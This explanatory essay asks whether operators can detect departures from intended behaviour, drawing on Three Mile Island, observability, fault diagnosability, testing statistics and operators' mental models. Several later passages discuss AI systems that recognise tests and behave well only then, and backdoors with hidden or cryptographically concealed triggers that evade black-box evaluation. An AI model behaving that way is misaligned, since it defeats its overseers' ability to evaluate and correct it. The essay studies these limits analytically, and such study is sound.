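# Whether operators can detect gaps between intended and actual behaviour of complex systems

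## Operators, instructions and the ways behaviour can depart from them

People who run a complex system, such as a power station, a company or an AI model, seldom see much of it directly. They give it instructions and judge from a few instruments or reports whether it is doing what they intended. Control engineers, computer scientists, economists, psychologists and accident investigators have all studied whether people can tell when it is not, mostly in separate literatures. An operator, in the broad sense, is any person, team or organisation that instructs a system and is responsible for noticing when it departs from those instructions.

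### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the control-room crew believed for more than two hours that an open valve was shut, and the reactor partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the pumps supplying the plant's steam generators stopped shortly after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March. The water cooling the reactor heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as it should. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The crew assumed that it had shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had been switched off to signal it to close.

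The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the water in the reactor coolant system, escaped through the valve and through a drain line that the crew were using because they thought the system was too full.

Several other signs contradicted the light. The drain pipe below the valve was hot. Under one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F meant an open valve, and under another, the crew should have closed the backup block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because the relief valve or one near it leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later found readings of about 198°F in the logs. He remembered seeing around 230°F that morning and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's first opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water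 in the sump of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak. Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, soon learned that the sump held more than six feet of water. He did not know where it came from and recommended stopping the sump pumps. The neutron count in the core rose above normal, another sign that steam was forcing water away from the fuel. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the crew switched them off to prevent damage.

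By then the crew had made their most damaging mistake. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps had started automatically, pouring some 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. Within minutes the crew cut this to under 100, because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained never to let the system fill completely. Each man on shift held a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but none had a gauge that showed whether water covered the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel holding the core was always full in normal running, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. Staff took a high water level in the pressurizer to mean that the core was covered.

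Somebody closed the block valve at 6:22, and the loss of water stopped. The commission could not settle whose idea this was. Leland Rogers, the reactor supplier's representative, recalled asking about the valve on a conference call. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try, which would mean they ended the leak without having detected it.

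### The control loop and its two gaps

Engineers describe this kind of situation as a control loop. The operator has a goal (keep the core covered and cool) and issues a command (close the valve). The system responds or fails to respond. A sensor returns a reading, and the operator interprets it using a model, a set of beliefs about how the system's parts and actions affect one another. The operator bases the next command on that interpretation.

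Two different things went wrong in the loop at Three Mile Island. The command was to close and the valve stayed open, which is an execution gap: a difference between what the instructions asked for and what the system did. A specification gap is a difference between what the operator wanted and what the instructions, objective or target actually asked for. The crew wanted a covered core, but the target they steered by was the level in the pressurizer. That level was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, and when they throttled the emergency pumps to hold it down, the pumps did exactly as commanded. (This vocabulary is not the commission's. In the findings of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the crew were "conditioned" to maintain the specified level.)

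The two gaps were also linked, and the core would not have been damaged without both. In normal running, the water level in the pressurizer was a good proxy for the amount of water in the core. It became misleading because the open valve let the pressure fall until water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The commission concluded that the emergency pumps, if left alone, would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open. If the valve had closed, the incident would have been a minor inconvenience.

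To notice either kind of departure, an operator needs a measurement that changes when the departure occurs. The light did not help, because it looked the same whether the valve was open or shut. The thermometer on the drain pipe did respond. But the operator also needs a model of what the reading should be. The crew expected the pipe to be hot, near 200°F on an ordinary day and hotter just after the valve had lifted, so 230°F did not look wrong to them. Someone must then compare the reading with the expected value, which takes attention. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, told the commission that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

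Even then, operators can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw that the pressurizer level was very high while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen before. He knew the readings did not match what he expected, but he apparently did not know why.

A model is coarse when it merges states or causes that the real system keeps apart. The crew's model merged "the valve has had the signal to close" with "the valve is closed". It also merged a pressurizer that is full because the whole system is full with one that is full because steam is displacing water elsewhere. There is nothing wrong with coarseness as such; nobody could run a reactor while keeping every pipe in mind, and both simplifications presumably served well enough on most days. The trouble comes when the merged states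 call for different actions. Here they called for opposite ones, since a system that is too full needs less water and a leaking one needs more. (Another crew had made the same confusion at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, though at 9 per cent power, and with the block valve shut after about 20 minutes, it did no serious harm.)

### Where the question comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who use machines that act too fast to interrupt need to be certain beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they truly want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war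 games and wins a nominal victory on points at the cost of national survival. In both cases the machine carries out its instruction perfectly but the instruction is wrong, so there is a specification gap but no execution gap.

Wiener also argued that being able to stop a machine is not enough if the operator lacks the information to decide whether to stop it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the muscles send back no sense of position. Much of his case rests on speed, which fits Three Mile Island poorly, because the crew had more than two hours and still did not see what was wrong. His other argument holds up better because it describes a handicap at any speed. He thought automatic programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

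The engineer Nancy Leveson later built a theory of accidents around what the operator believes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within its safety constraints, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The controller makes decisions using a "process model", which is STAMP's term for the operator's model. According to Leveson, controls often decay as people grow complacent or as the process changes and their process models become outdated.

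Analysts using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the theory's hazard analysis method, look for four kinds of unsafe action: failing to take a needed action, taking an action when it should not be taken, acting at the wrong time, and continuing an action for too long or not long enough. The Three Mile Island crew did all four. They left the block valve open, throttled the emergency pumps when the reactor needed them, waited almost an hour after closing the valve before restarting the pumps at high flow, and then ran them for only 18 minutes.

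Barrett and colleagues applied the method to systems that contain AI and listed ways in which a human controller's process model can be wrong. In one, developers mean to train a model to do X but write a reward for something slightly different, X′, and their tests, like the light, give the same reading in either case. This is a specification gap. Training may also leave a system that pursues some other goal Y but does well on the test cases, which is closer to an execution gap. They also include a case with no counterpart in a valve, in which a system can recognise a test and behaves well while it lasts, so the reading depends on the thing the tester is trying to measure.

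These scenarios do not show how often such things happen. Barrett and colleagues analysed one hypothetical deployment, in which an intelligence agency's AI agent flags possible bomb threats in chats, and considered only a simple loop with human controllers. They did not compare their framework with alternatives. As evidence that the approach is useful, they cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent in 2025 and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

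In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complained that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough capacity to counter disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit the larger one. It also requires a good model of whatever the operator is trying to influence, a condition they base on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. Sensing can fail without any instrument breaking. A bus company that reviews its routes using only data from its timetable app will undercount elderly passengers, and a party that relies on a months-old poll may not know that it has since lost its lead because of a scandal.

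This definition makes the operator's job easier. On the view of Chin and colleagues, one can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one, just as a delivery company does not steer its trucks and a shepherd can move a flock without controlling each sheep. An operator would then need to notice only the departures that endanger a goal it cares about. The definition's weakness is that whoever sets the goal decides what counts as "reliably", so two operators of the same system could disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

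### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A check on a system can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it fails to report a departure, and a false alarm, when it reports a departure that did not occur. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how often the check makes each error and on the base rate, which is the share of runs that depart.

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 departs, and that a check catches 90 per cent of departures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal runs. In 100,000 runs there will be about 100 departures, of which the check catches 90 and misses 10. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal runs. The operator therefore receives 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are real: 1.8 per cent. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

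*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Catching more departures would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would still be just under 2 per cent if the check missed nothing. Reducing false alarms would help more, but their rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent before even half the alarms were real. A pass is more useful than the low share of real alarms might suggest, because it lowers the chance that a run is a departure from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 9,500, although the check still misses 10 departures.

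The drain pipe temperature at Three Mile Island was a signal of this sort. A slight leak already kept the pipe well above the 130°F mark on ordinary days, so a reading above that mark no longer distinguished a stuck valve from normal operation. An operator who learns to ignore such a signal will nearly always be right, but will miss the rare departure it is meant to indicate.

Researchers can work out from theory which departures would not show up in the measurements, provided the theory's assumptions fit the system. In experiments, they usually plant the faults themselves, so they can count how many the operators miss, but they often use short tasks in which faults are far more common than in real operation. Accident reports and field records come from real work with real stakes, but they include only the departures that someone eventually noticed.

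## What control theory says about when a departure shows in the measurements

Suppose an operator instructs a system to put 50 litres of water in each of two tanks, but it puts 80 in one and 20 in the other. The tanks share one gauge, which shows their total. It reads 100 litres in either case, so the operator cannot yet notice the execution gap.

The tanks then drain, the first by 10 per cent an hour and the second by 20 per cent. Had both started at 50 litres, they would hold 45 and 40 an hour later and the gauge would read 85. From 80 and 20 they go to 72 and 16, and the gauge reads 88. An operator who knows both rates can calculate the starting levels from the second reading. If the first tank started with *x* litres, that reading is 0.9*x* + 0.8(100 − *x*), or 80 + 0.1*x*, so a reading of 88 means *x* was 80.

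### Observability

Control engineers call a system observable if its internal state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs over some period. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines observability by its opposite, calling a state unobservable if it gives the same outputs as a state of zero whatever the inputs. For a pair like the tanks to be observable, the two rates must differ, according to syscop's course notes *Output Feedback Control*. If both tanks lost 15 per cent an hour, a gauge reading of 100 would fall to 85, then 72.25, and so on, however the water was divided between them.

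Watching for longer would not help. The tanks are a linear system, so the effects of different starting amounts add up. Dahleh and colleagues show that in a linear system with *n* internal quantities, readings after the first *n* add no information about the starting amounts. Each later reading is a combination of earlier ones. With the original drain rates, for example, each reading equals 1.7 times the one before it minus 0.72 times the one before that, so the operator could calculate the third reading from the first two.

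The timing of readings also matters. Dahleh and colleagues describe an oscillating particle whose position an instrument samples at intervals of exactly half its period. If the particle starts at the midpoint, it is there at every sample, so the readings are the same whether it is moving fast or standing still. Sampling more often removes the problem.

Observability is a yes-or-no property, and a system can have it even when small measurement errors make the estimates nearly useless. In the tank calculation, an error of 1 litre in the second reading changes the estimate of *x* by 10 litres. If the rates were 10 and 11 per cent, the system would still be observable, but the same error would change the estimate by 100 litres, the total amount of water.

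Sometimes a hidden difference does no harm. Engineers use a weaker condition, detectability, which, according to syscop, requires only that the unstable parts of the system's behaviour be observable. Two tanks that both drain at 15 per cent meet this condition because the imbalance the gauge cannot show shrinks as they empty.

### Residuals and thresholds

An operator who knows only that the tanks lose about 15 per cent an hour on average expects a reading of 85 but sees 88. The difference between the sensor reading a model predicts and the actual reading is called a residual, and here it is 3 litres. If the operator tolerates errors of up to 4 litres, the operator accepts the reading.

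The operator needs that tolerance to avoid false alarms. Even in a normal run, when both tanks start at 50, the average rate is slightly wrong, and the forecast is off by about 3.4 litres after thirteen hours. A tolerance of only 3 litres would trigger a false alarm in the tenth hour. With the coarse model, the operator must therefore choose between false alarms and a tolerance wide enough to miss the real departure for a while.

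How long the departure goes undetected depends on how the operator forecasts. An operator who keeps to the original forecast, made from the starting volume of 100 litres, would expect 72.25 litres after two hours. The reading would be 77.6, and the difference of 5.35 is outside the tolerance. An operator who makes a new forecast each hour from the latest reading would expect 74.8, so the residual would be only 2.8. It falls to 2.6 the next hour and keeps shrinking, so this operator never gets an alarm.

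In a Luenberger observer, a computer runs a model of the system alongside the system itself and corrects its estimate of the state by some multiple of the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. A large multiple makes the estimate converge quickly but passes on more of the sensor's noise. The advice from syscop is to make the observer faster than the controller that relies on it, but not by much.

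Noise also creates a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose a gauge reports once a minute, its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 litre, and a fault adds a steady 1 litre to each residual. If the alarm sounds above 3 litres, false alarms occur about every 12 hours, and the fault takes an average of 44 minutes to show. Raising the threshold to 4 litres reduces false alarms to about one every 22 days but increases the average delay to 12 hours.

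The operator can do better by averaging. The average of a block of 16 readings has a standard deviation of only a quarter of a litre, so the operator can lower the threshold to 0.75 litres. False alarms then occur about every eight days, and a fault that begins at the start of a block takes about 19 minutes to show. However, a very large fault, which one reading would have revealed, may not show until the block ends. Averaging also does not remove errors that are not independent, such as those caused by a drifting gauge.

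All of this concerns execution gaps. If the order for 50 litres in each tank was itself a mistake, a system that follows it produces no residual.

### Faults that feedback hides

A controller that corrects errors can make a fault harder to see. For example, a heater might normally run at 60 per cent of full power to keep a room at its target temperature. If the heater loses a fifth of its effect, the room begins to cool and the controller raises the command. The command settles at 75 per cent, since four-fifths of 75 is 60, and the temperature returns to the target. A person watching the thermometer sees only a brief dip.

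The heater has lost much of its reserve, though. At full power it now gives only 80 per cent of its original maximum heat. On a night that needs 85 per cent, the controller commands full power and the room still gets cold. The fault may be months old by then, and it shows when heat is most needed.

The temperature is a poor indicator of this fault because the controller holds it constant. The command is a better indicator, but cold weather raises it too. To tell a weak heater from a cold day, the operator needs a model that predicts the command from the outdoor temperature. The 15 extra points can then be treated like any other residual.

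Designers of fault-tolerant systems rely on the same effect. In *Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Class of Nonlinear MIMO Systems*, Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini use a baseline controller to keep all the system's signals within bounds until the fault is detected, then reconfigure the controller to compensate. The feedback gives the operator time to diagnose the fault, but only if the operator monitors something other than the output that the feedback protects.

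### Diagnosability

Some faults happen all at once, as when a valve sticks. To study these, engineers often model a system as a set of discrete states and the events that move it between them. The operator's log records only some of the events, and the faults are not among them. Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave the standard definition of diagnosability for such models in 1995. They were working with an engineer from Johnson Controls on heating and ventilation systems, where sensors are few and parts are hard to reach.

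*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) restates the definition of a diagnosable fault as one whose every occurrence can be detected with certainty within a bounded number of events. More exactly, there must be some number *n* such that, once *n* events have followed the fault, every run of the system that would have produced the same log also contains the fault. This must hold for every sequence of events that leads to the fault and every sequence that can follow it, so a single exception makes the fault undiagnosable.

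A system is not diagnosable if a faulty run and a normal run can look the same indefinitely. For example, a valve's log might alternate between "open" and "shut" while the valve works, but read "shut" every time once it has stuck. A single "shut" is ambiguous, but two in a row prove the fault. (The documentation of diagnosis software from FAU, a German university, includes an abstract machine that works this way.) If the log recorded only "cycle completed", the working valve and the stuck one would produce the same entries forever, and no observer of the log could tell them apart.

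Recording the time of each event can make a fault detectable. Cassez, in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, discusses a machine that emits a signal *a* and, if healthy, a signal *b* within 3 time units. If the fault can occur only after more than 3 units, a *b* later than 3 units proves that the fault has occurred. But if the fault can occur after 2 units, both a healthy run and a faulty one can emit *b* at 2.7. Nothing observable happens after that, so an observer can never tell the two runs apart.

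An algorithm can check for such pairs of runs before anyone builds the system. It combines two copies of the model, one in which the fault has happened and one in which it never does, and lets them proceed only while their logs agree. If it finds a loop in which the faulty copy can keep running, the fault is not diagnosable, and the loop shows how the fault would stay hidden. Otherwise, the fault is diagnosable. According to Lafortune and colleagues, two groups developed this method independently in the early 2000s. Cassez reports that its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of states. He also reports that in a diagnosable model with *N* states, the fault shows within 2*N*² steps of happening, or 200 steps for a model with ten states.

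Real systems have far more than ten. Twenty components with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and the algorithm has to consider pairs of them. *A New Approach for Diagnosability Analysis of Petri Nets Using Verifier Nets* (Cabasino, Giua and colleagues, 2012) extends the check to some systems with infinitely many states, but still assumes the analyst knows the system's structure and starting state.

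The check also covers only faults that someone has put into the model. Lafortune and colleagues recount that the Michigan group explicitly modelled each fault, including valves stuck open or closed, pumps and controllers failing on or off, and faulty sensors. The group targeted abrupt faults like these and left gradual ones, such as a drifting sensor, to other methods.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

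An operator without a model of the system can still test it many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent checks find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When the checks do find none, setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred checks without a failure give a bound of about 3 per cent, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 such checks.

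The formula assumes that a check never misses a failure. If checks catch only 90 per cent of failures, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*. The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. A thousand checks that repeat ten scenarios a hundred times each may provide little more evidence than ten checks, and the bound for ten clean checks is 26 per cent.

The harder assumption to meet is that the system will be used in conditions like those of the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers AI models whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. It proves that an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk if the trigger is likely to occur only a few times, or not at all, in testing. For example, if a trigger that always causes a failure occurs in 1 test in 10,000 but in 1 real use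 in 10, a thousand tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The operator would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3 per cent, when it is actually 10 per cent.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also has a result on deliberate concealment. If certain cryptographic functions are as hard to invert as researchers believe, someone with a secret key could activate unsafe behaviour that no evaluator without the key could feasibly distinguish from safe behaviour. This is a worst case and does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, but it means that a clean record cannot rule them out.

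Even without a hidden trigger, it is hard to say which conditions count as "like those tested" for an AI agent. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the relevant situations are all those where someone might realistically deploy the agent and it could do harm, which excludes very little. A few serious deviations could also change whether the agent counts as safe overall, even if it behaves well in most situations.

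### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An operator could try to do better by working out an agent's goals and predicting its choices from them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how far this approach can go, under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has a causal model of the world and always picks the decision it expects to yield the highest utility. The observer can see that utility, the agent's decisions and the circumstances in which it makes them. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

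The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, A worked for 60 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Only 40 per cent of the original patients had that level naturally. Among them, A always worked and B worked half the time. Nobody knows how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, so A could work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and B for between 20 and 80 per cent.

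One causal model that fits all the data predicts that treatment A will succeed 80 per cent of the time in the new conditions and treatment B 20 per cent. Another model fits the data equally well but predicts 40 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. Two AIs using these models would have behaved identically so far, but now the first would choose A and the second B.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, the worst result consistent with the data for some alternative must be better than the best result consistent with the data for that decision. This condition is easier to meet if the new conditions were already common in the data. If 90 per cent of patients had had the relevant blood pressure, only 10 per cent would be unknown, and a lead of more than 10 percentage points across all patients would be enough. Watching the agent in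 several environments also narrows the range of possible results. If the observer knows that something about the environment will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

They also relax the assumption that the observer can see what the agent is maximising. Suppose the AI has its own measure of a good outcome, which agrees with the observed measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the observed measure shows a success. In the original example, A could trail B by at most 40 percentage points on the AI's measure. That limit now rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it rises to 100, so the data give no information.

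These ranges may be too pessimistic about real systems, since they allow for every causal model that fits the data, including strange ones that training might never produce. Bellot and colleagues show that some knowledge of the causal structure narrows the ranges. But that knowledge must come from a source other than the agent's behaviour, so they see their results as a reason to study or design agents' world models directly.

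### Which results carry over to AI

The rule that *n* readings are enough depends on linearity, and AI systems are not linear. A program with a memory can behave normally for a thousand steps and then behave differently on the next because of a date or a phrase in its input. The diagnosability check also applies to nonlinear systems, but it requires a model of the system with the faults marked. A neural network's developers can read every number in it, but they have no diagram that labels its states as intended or unintended, and they cannot list in advance every way it might go wrong.

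The impossibility results require far fewer assumptions. If a faulty run and a normal run produce the same readings, no observer can tell them apart, whether the system is a pair of tanks or a language model. Operators can only distinguish them by measuring something else, such as the level in one of the tanks or the command to the heater. Operators of an AI system usually find it difficult to know whether two such runs exist, because finding them requires the kind of model that they lack.

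## How simple an operator's model of a system can be

Airline pilots work from a simplified picture of the autopilot, based on manuals, training and the cockpit displays, rather than keeping its every state in mind. This picture is usually enough. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann describe a way to check, before anyone flies the aircraft, whether such a picture is enough for a particular task.

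### Running the machine and the model in step

The check needs two state diagrams. One shows all the machine's states and the events that move it between them, including button presses and automatic changes. The other shows the operator's model, which normally has far fewer states. The analyst must also specify which machine states the operator needs to tell apart, for example acceptable and forbidden ones.

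A computer then feeds the same events to both diagrams and records each pair of states they reach. A pair is an error state if the machine is in an acceptable state according to the model but not in reality, or the reverse. It is a blocking state if the machine can undergo an event that is impossible in the model. If no reachable pair is an error state or a blocking state, the model is adequate for the task. The procedure resembles the search for hidden faults with two copies of a system, except that the operator's model replaces one of the copies.

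Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, use a machine small enough to check by hand. Two switches control one light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a woman in the house works both switches but cannot see the light, which is in a garden shed. Her model might be that the light is on whenever the first switch is up. If both switches start down and she flips the second, the light comes on, but under her model it should be off. This mismatch is an error state.

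She could instead believe that every flip changes the light. If she starts with both switches down and the light off, this model matches the machine in all four switch positions. Like the failed model, it has two states, "on" and "off". But it treats the two positions that light the shed as one state and the two that leave it dark as the other, whereas the failed model merges a lit position with a dark one.

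If a timer also turned the light off at midnight, the successful model would have a blocking state, because it does not include that event. If an electrician needed to know the position of each switch, no two-state model would be enough.

Degani and Heymann's own example takes longer to fail. The machine's states are numbered and the model's are lettered, and one run goes through the pairs 1A, 3B, 5A, 1B and 4B. At the end, the machine is in a forbidden state but the operator believes that all is well. A trial that stopped after three events would find no error. By then the machine is back in state 1, but the model is in B instead of A, so the operator thinks of the machine differently than at the start. The fourth event takes the machine to state 4 and leaves the model in B.

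Another model with the same number of states passes the test on the same machine, so the number of states is a poor guide to whether an operator's model is too simple.

An analyst can find a good set of merged states systematically if the operator can see every event and each event has only one possible result in each machine state. The analyst starts with the groups that the task requires the operator to distinguish, such as "acceptable" and "forbidden". If the same event takes two states in one group to different groups, the analyst separates those two states, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. The remaining groups form the smallest model that can follow the machine without error. The light in the shed needs no splits, because every flip takes both lit positions to dark ones and both dark positions to lit ones.

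### The autopilot's capture mode

Degani and Heymann applied their method to the autopilot of a commercial airliner. As the aircraft nears the altitude the pilots selected, the autopilot enters a "capture" mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off. If a pilot selects a different altitude during the capture, the aircraft sometimes levels off and sometimes begins a climb with no upper limit. The outcome depends on a value that is not shown anywhere in the cockpit.

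The pilots can therefore take the same action in what looks to them like the same situation, and the aircraft may either level off or begin the unlimited climb. If their model includes only one of these results, it will be wrong whenever the other occurs. A model with both is accurate, but the pilots cannot use it to predict which result they will get.

Degani and Heymann describe an incident that a crew reported. Air traffic control had cleared the aircraft down to 24,000 feet, but it went on climbing. The crew noticed only when the controller asked about their altitude. They were at 28,500 feet, 4,500 feet above the cleared altitude.

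Training alone cannot solve this problem. An instructor can teach pilots the two possible results and the rule that decides between them, but pilots will not have the number they need to apply the rule in the cockpit. They could learn to avoid changing the altitude during a capture, but a controller may instruct them to change it at that moment. They could also learn to watch the altimeter after any such change. If they looked in time, they would detect an unlimited climb even if they had not predicted it, but experiments are needed to determine how often pilots do so. A more complete remedy is to display the missing value or make the autopilot respond in the same way every time.

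Engineers call the general problem mode confusion, which Bolton and colleagues describe as being unable to keep track of the automation's state or mode. They trace it to an interface that gives too little feedback and to a poor understanding of how the automation works, though training addresses only the poor understanding.

Their review also describes the limits of this kind of checking. As in the search for hidden faults, the number of combinations can become too large to check. Continuous quantities, such as altitude and speed, are harder still, and the techniques available when the review appeared could handle at most about half a dozen of them. If the diagram of the machine is inaccurate, the software may find problems that the real machine does not have or miss problems that it does have.

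The diagram of the operator is probably less accurate than the diagram of the machine. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) says that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, while a model of a person has to account for behavioural, neurological and social factors that are difficult to formalise. An analyst who takes the operator's model from a training manual assumes that the pilot remembers everything in it. If the design fails the test, even such a pilot will sometimes be misled. A pass is weaker evidence, since real pilots' beliefs may differ from the manual.

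### Total cholesterol and merged causes

The causes in an operator's model can be too coarse, just as its states can. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), by the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, uses the example of total cholesterol, which is mainly low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. In the example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

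Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 150 and an HDL level of 50, for a total of 200, and a doctor orders the total lowered to 180. One treatment could lower LDL to 130, which reduces the patient's risk, while another could lower HDL to 30, which increases it. Both treatments satisfy the order, and a lab report giving only the total would show 180 either way. If the doctor wanted to protect the patient's heart, the second treatment leaves a specification gap.

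The effect of lowering total cholesterol depends on which kind of cholesterol changes, so more data on totals alone would not determine it. If most patients in a study differed in their LDL, those with a higher total would have more heart disease, so a doctor could predict risk quite well from the total. But the prediction could be wrong for a drug that worked on HDL.

Researchers on causal abstraction study when a coarse causal model can stand in for a detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) requires that two ways of predicting an intervention's effect agree. The first is to work out the effect in the detailed model and then summarise the result in coarse terms. The second is to summarise the intervention first and then use only the coarse model. Total cholesterol fails this test because two treatments can both lower the total by 20 but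 have opposite effects on heart disease.

This is close to the requirement that the autopilot failed to meet. If a model treats several situations as one, the same command must have the same result in all of them, at least in the terms the model uses. For example, a model that predicts only whether a patient develops heart disease can ignore any difference between two drugs that does not affect that outcome.

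Few coarse models meet the condition exactly, so Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern (2019) developed approximate versions, which allow the two predictions to differ by a limited amount. How the difference is measured matters a good deal. Suppose that lowering LDL by 20 points prevents 4 cases of heart disease per 1,000 patients, that lowering HDL by 20 points causes 8 more, and that 95 per cent of patients receive a drug that lowers LDL while the rest receive one that lowers HDL. Lowering total cholesterol by 20 points then prevents an average of 3.4 cases per 1,000. A coarse model that predicts this figure for everyone is off by 0.6 for patients on the LDL drug and by 11.4 for those on the HDL drug. Its average error is only about 1.1, which might look acceptable. But its error for patients on the HDL drug is about ten times as large, and it predicts that the drug will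 help them when it actually harms them.

The average also depends on how often each drug is used. If doctors began prescribing the HDL drug to half their patients, lowering the total would cause 2 extra cases per 1,000 on average, and the old model would have the wrong sign for the population as a whole.

### How many responses an operator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, approached the question of simplicity by counting. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different responses a regulator needs. (A regulator, in this literature, is anything that tries to hold an outcome steady, whether a thermostat or a person.)

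Suppose six different faults can occur in a machine, and giving the same response to two different faults always produces two different outcomes. With one response, the operator will get six different outcomes. With two responses, at least one must be used for three or more faults, so there are at least three different outcomes. To get the same good outcome every time, the operator needs six responses.

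*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, states this as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. Variety here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so six faults and two responses give log 6 − log 2, which is log 3. K stands for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a response, as thick walls do for the temperature of a house. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to a theorem of Claude Shannon's on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

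The law also limits how coarse the operator's model can be. An operator who always responds the same way to a given state of the model can give no more different responses than the model has states. An operator who needs six different responses therefore needs a model with at least six states, and must be able to tell from the instruments which state applies.

But the law depends heavily on the assumption that one response cannot work for two disturbances. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could lead designers to miss options for effective controllers. Counterexamples to the assumption are easy to find. At Three Mile Island, closing the block valve would have stopped the leak whatever had kept the relief valve open, so an operator could have stopped it without knowing whether the cause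 was a jammed valve, a broken spring or a wiring fault.

How simple an operator's model can be therefore depends on how many groups of disturbances call for different responses, and there may be far fewer groups than disturbances. The crew needed to distinguish a leaking system from an overfull one, and a model with two states would have been enough for that.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

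In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made the stronger claim that, given their theorem, making models is compulsory rather than optional for anyone who wants to regulate a complex system. They also applied the theorem to the brain, which they said must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

In their set-up, an outcome depends on the state of the system and on the regulator's response. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The regulator has a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state of the system.

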